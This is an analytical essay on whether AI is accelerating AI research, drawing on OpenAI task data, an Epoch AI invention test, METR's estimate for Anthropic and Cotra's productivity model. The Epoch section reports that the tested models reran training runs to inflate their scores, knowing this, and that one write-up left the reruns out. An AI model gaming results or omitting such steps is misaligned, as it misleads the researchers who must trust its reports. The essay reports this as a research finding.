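Some of the best evidence on specified tasks comes from OpenAI, where researchers hand much of their daily work to coding agents. For *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether each task succeeded, grouped the tasks by how long they would take a person, and left out those with uncertain outcomes.

In OpenAI's newer report, from November, agents completed an estimated 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks without human help in October, up from 23% in March, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25% of the time at writing the code that runs finished models for users.

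OpenAI cautioned that researchers may have changed which tasks they give to agents. If they stopped delegating tasks that agents do badly, the success rate would rise even if the agents hadn't improved. But the September report also describes researchers delegating longer and higher-level tasks as the year went on, which could lower the success rate. So the increase is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

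A researcher chose and described each of these tasks. People at OpenAI still set the research priorities and decided which ideas to pursue, and high-level planning was a very small part of what the agents wrote. In the six months before the September report, a person also had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. The figures are therefore good evidence that AI systems can carry out specified research work, but weak evidence about whether they can decide what to build.

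### Inventing a new method

The research group Epoch AI tested invention more directly. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which two AI models, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5, had to invent a technique for the later stages of training a language model. The technique had to beat a strong existing one. Each model had 3,000 hours of processor time and no internet access. Owen and Bye compared the results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a technique in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Human researchers had recently published SDPO, but neither model had seen the paper.

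Neither model came close to matching SDPO. On a generous assessment, Sol's technique produced 35% of SDPO's improvement. But it made training much slower, and the figure dropped to 15% when Owen and Bye compared scores after similar amounts of training time and removed gains that fell outside the task. Even this improvement seems to have come from copying older techniques that Sol had access to. Fable 5's technique produced no improvement.

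Both models also repeated nearly identical training runs so that random variation would make their techniques look better. Their transcripts show that they knew this would inflate their scores, and Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Sol's write-up didn't mention the reruns. A human researcher would have to check all such work carefully, which would use up some of the time the AI saves.

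The experiment covered only one problem, and SDPO was a high standard to match. It worked well enough to become a paper, while many human attempts to invent a training technique fail. A typical researcher with 3,000 hours of processor time might not have matched it either.

That explanation is weaker for the newer models that Owen and Bye tested. GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 had apparently memorised details of SDPO during training, so they didn't have to invent anything. Astra got the best score of any model by partly reconstructing SDPO. Fable 5.1 also tried to reconstruct it but stopped after several experiments failed. Neither matched the original result, so the models have trouble both thinking of a good idea and making it work.

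*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes two case studies that support a similar conclusion. Agents had six days to work on the central questions of two unpublished papers, and the papers' authors graded the results. The agents did all the engineering without human help, but the authors rejected the research in both cases. Most tests of AI research use problems where a computer can easily check the answer, so they tend to miss this kind of failure. Two papers are a very small sample, though, and authors may judge someone else's approach to their own question harshly.

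### Speeding up research without inventing much

AI systems can still make research much faster if they do the engineering while people supply most of the ideas. METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, investigated how much AI had sped up research at Anthropic. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that the company was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, at least on well-specified tasks.

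Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the eleven-week investigation behind this estimate. METR staff held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staffing and AI use. Their main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. After October 2025, the score rose 1.9 times as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

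The confidence interval understates the uncertainty, because the result also depends on how METR analysed the data. Other ways of analysing it gave estimates between 1.1 and 2.9, and the estimate was 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. That figure may be lower because the index understated how good Anthropic's earlier models were, which would make Anthropic's recent progress look faster than it was. METR wouldn't be surprised if the true figure was closer to 1.3 or 3.

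METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. If the rate has doubled, AI alone would have raised it to about 1.8 times the old rate. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration, but thinks that factors other than AI probably contributed in late 2025.

Outsiders can't check the 80% figure because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other AI developers. Much of this evidence also had several plausible interpretations. METR took no payment for the work, but Anthropic gave it free access to its models.

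METR also found that AI couldn't yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, although researchers at Anthropic saw "signs of life". This fits with the poor results on inventing new methods. fergusq was right that building AI systems to a specification doesn't imply the ability to invent better ones, but AI can speed up progress without that ability. If it does the specified work quickly, it can help people build the next model sooner, and that model can then take over more of the work. People still choose what to build, unlike in the process in the background text, but this could produce some of the same acceleration.

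### How much faster the researchers work

If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have made the researchers much more than twice as fast. Cotra (2026) estimates how much more in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Cotra works at METR but didn't take part in the investigation or see the redacted evidence.

Progress comes from both better software and more training compute. If the two used to contribute equally and compute keeps growing at the old rate, software has to improve three times as fast for the overall rate of progress to double. Cotra allows for a range of two to three.

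Finding better software takes both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If these matter equally, and progress depends on the square root of their product, then tripling software progress with the same experimental compute requires nine times as much labour, and doubling it requires four times as much. Researchers who work faster also use up the easy ideas sooner, so Cotra raises the estimate to about ten. Anthropic staff informally report a speed-up of about twelve.

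A survey at OpenAI suggests a much smaller effect. According to EconoTimes, the median researcher there would give up 40% of their team's headcount to keep the best coding agents. If 60% of a team with these agents can do as much as the whole team without them, the agents make each person about 1.7 times as productive. The companies may differ, and people may be bad at answering hypothetical questions like this. The researchers may also have been comparing the best agents with older ones rather than with none.

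Still, 1.7 is far below ten, and Cotra's estimate depends heavily on METR's central figure. If AI has made overall progress only 1.3 times as fast, the same method gives a labour speed-up of about 2.6 before the adjustment for harder ideas, which is much easier to reconcile with the survey.

### Whether the gains would continue

An intelligence explosion requires each improvement in AI to speed up research enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding the next one. A one-off doubling in the pace of research would be important, but it wouldn't be enough. Cotra thinks that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Lorica reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration during the next year.

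A simple model shows what the outcome depends on. Let $r$ be the number of times that software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Suppose that AI does all the research and the supply of chips is fixed. Each time efficiency doubles, the same chips can do twice as much AI research per day. But the next doubling of efficiency requires $2^{1/r}$ times as much research as the last one, so it takes

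$$\frac{2^{1/r}}{2} = 2^{1/r-1}$$

times as long.

When $r$ is 1, every doubling takes the same amount of time. When $r$ is 1.2, each doubling takes about 11% less time than the one before, so progress accelerates. When $r$ is 0.7, each takes about 35% more time, so progress slows. If the first doubling takes six months, ten doublings, which would make the software about a thousand times as efficient, would take about three years with an $r$ of 1.2 and about 27 years with an $r$ of 0.7.

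Past progress doesn't give a reliable value of $r$, because AI companies added researchers and chips at the same time. Suppose someone estimates an $r$ of 1.2 from a period when both grew together. If labour and experimental compute matter equally, as in Cotra's calculation, then with a fixed supply of chips each doubling would take about 26% longer than the last, instead of 11% less time. But more efficient software also lets researchers run more experiments on the same chips, which could cancel out much of this effect. I think the argument over the fourth step depends mainly on how much a fixed supply of chips would slow progress, and none of the evidence from OpenAI, Epoch AI or METR settles that.

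METR's estimate is an average over about a year, so it doesn't show whether progress was still speeding up at the end of that year. People were still doing an important part of the research, and the company's supply of chips wasn't fixed. The estimate does show that AI was helping more than before. As Cotra points out, that help would have to keep growing just to maintain the new, faster rate of progress, because ideas run out faster and the human workforce grows only about as fast as it used to.

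The parts of research that AI can't do may also limit the gains. If AI did nine tenths of the work instantly and had no effect on the rest, research would go ten times as fast, and making the AI better at that work wouldn't speed research up further. OpenAI expects the tasks hardest to automate to take up a growing share of researchers' effort, and thinks computing power may become a more important limit as other bottlenecks disappear.

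### Forecasting automated research directly

fergusq's proposal to forecast automated research directly is easier to carry out now that AI companies measure it. Anthropic's safety policy, for example, includes a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". According to Cotra, Anthropic meets it when capabilities progress, or the company expects it to progress, twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research. AI automation must also be a plausible cause. Anthropic told investors in the autumn of 2026 that it might meet the threshold imminently, and Cotra thinks that it already had.

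This threshold is much closer to what Colbourn is worried about than the ability to write a program that writes a speech recogniser. It would still be difficult to use in a forecasting question, because METR's estimates of the acceleration range from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the analysis. Reasonable people could therefore disagree about whether Anthropic had crossed a threshold of two, and most of the evidence that might settle this is confidential.

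OpenAI aimed to have an automated "research intern" by September 2026 and an automated AI researcher by March 2028. It defines an intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled person a few days. OpenAI announced in September that it had reached the intern goal, but in October its agents completed only 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks without help. A system can apparently count as an intern even if it usually fails at much shorter tasks on its own, so a question based on this goal would need to specify how reliable the system has to be.

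Epoch AI has divided AI research and development into more than sixty tasks and rated each from 0 to 5 for how far current AI systems automate it. Forecasters could predict the share of tasks that AI will have taken over by a given date. This would show which parts of research AI is automating more slowly, but the ratings are a matter of judgement, and a high average could hide one or two unautomated tasks that delay all the others.

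Full automation of AI research is a far more demanding event than the one in the Metaculus question. Redwood Research's post on large software projects gives it slightly under a 30% chance by the end of 2028, up from about 15% before accounting for how well agents did on those projects, and calls these guesses fairly unstable. The Metaculus forecast from 2025 gives more than a 50% chance of an AI that can program a programmer of AIs by the same date. Different people made the two forecasts at different times, but the higher Metaculus probability makes sense if AI systems can meet that question's criterion well before they can do AI research without people.
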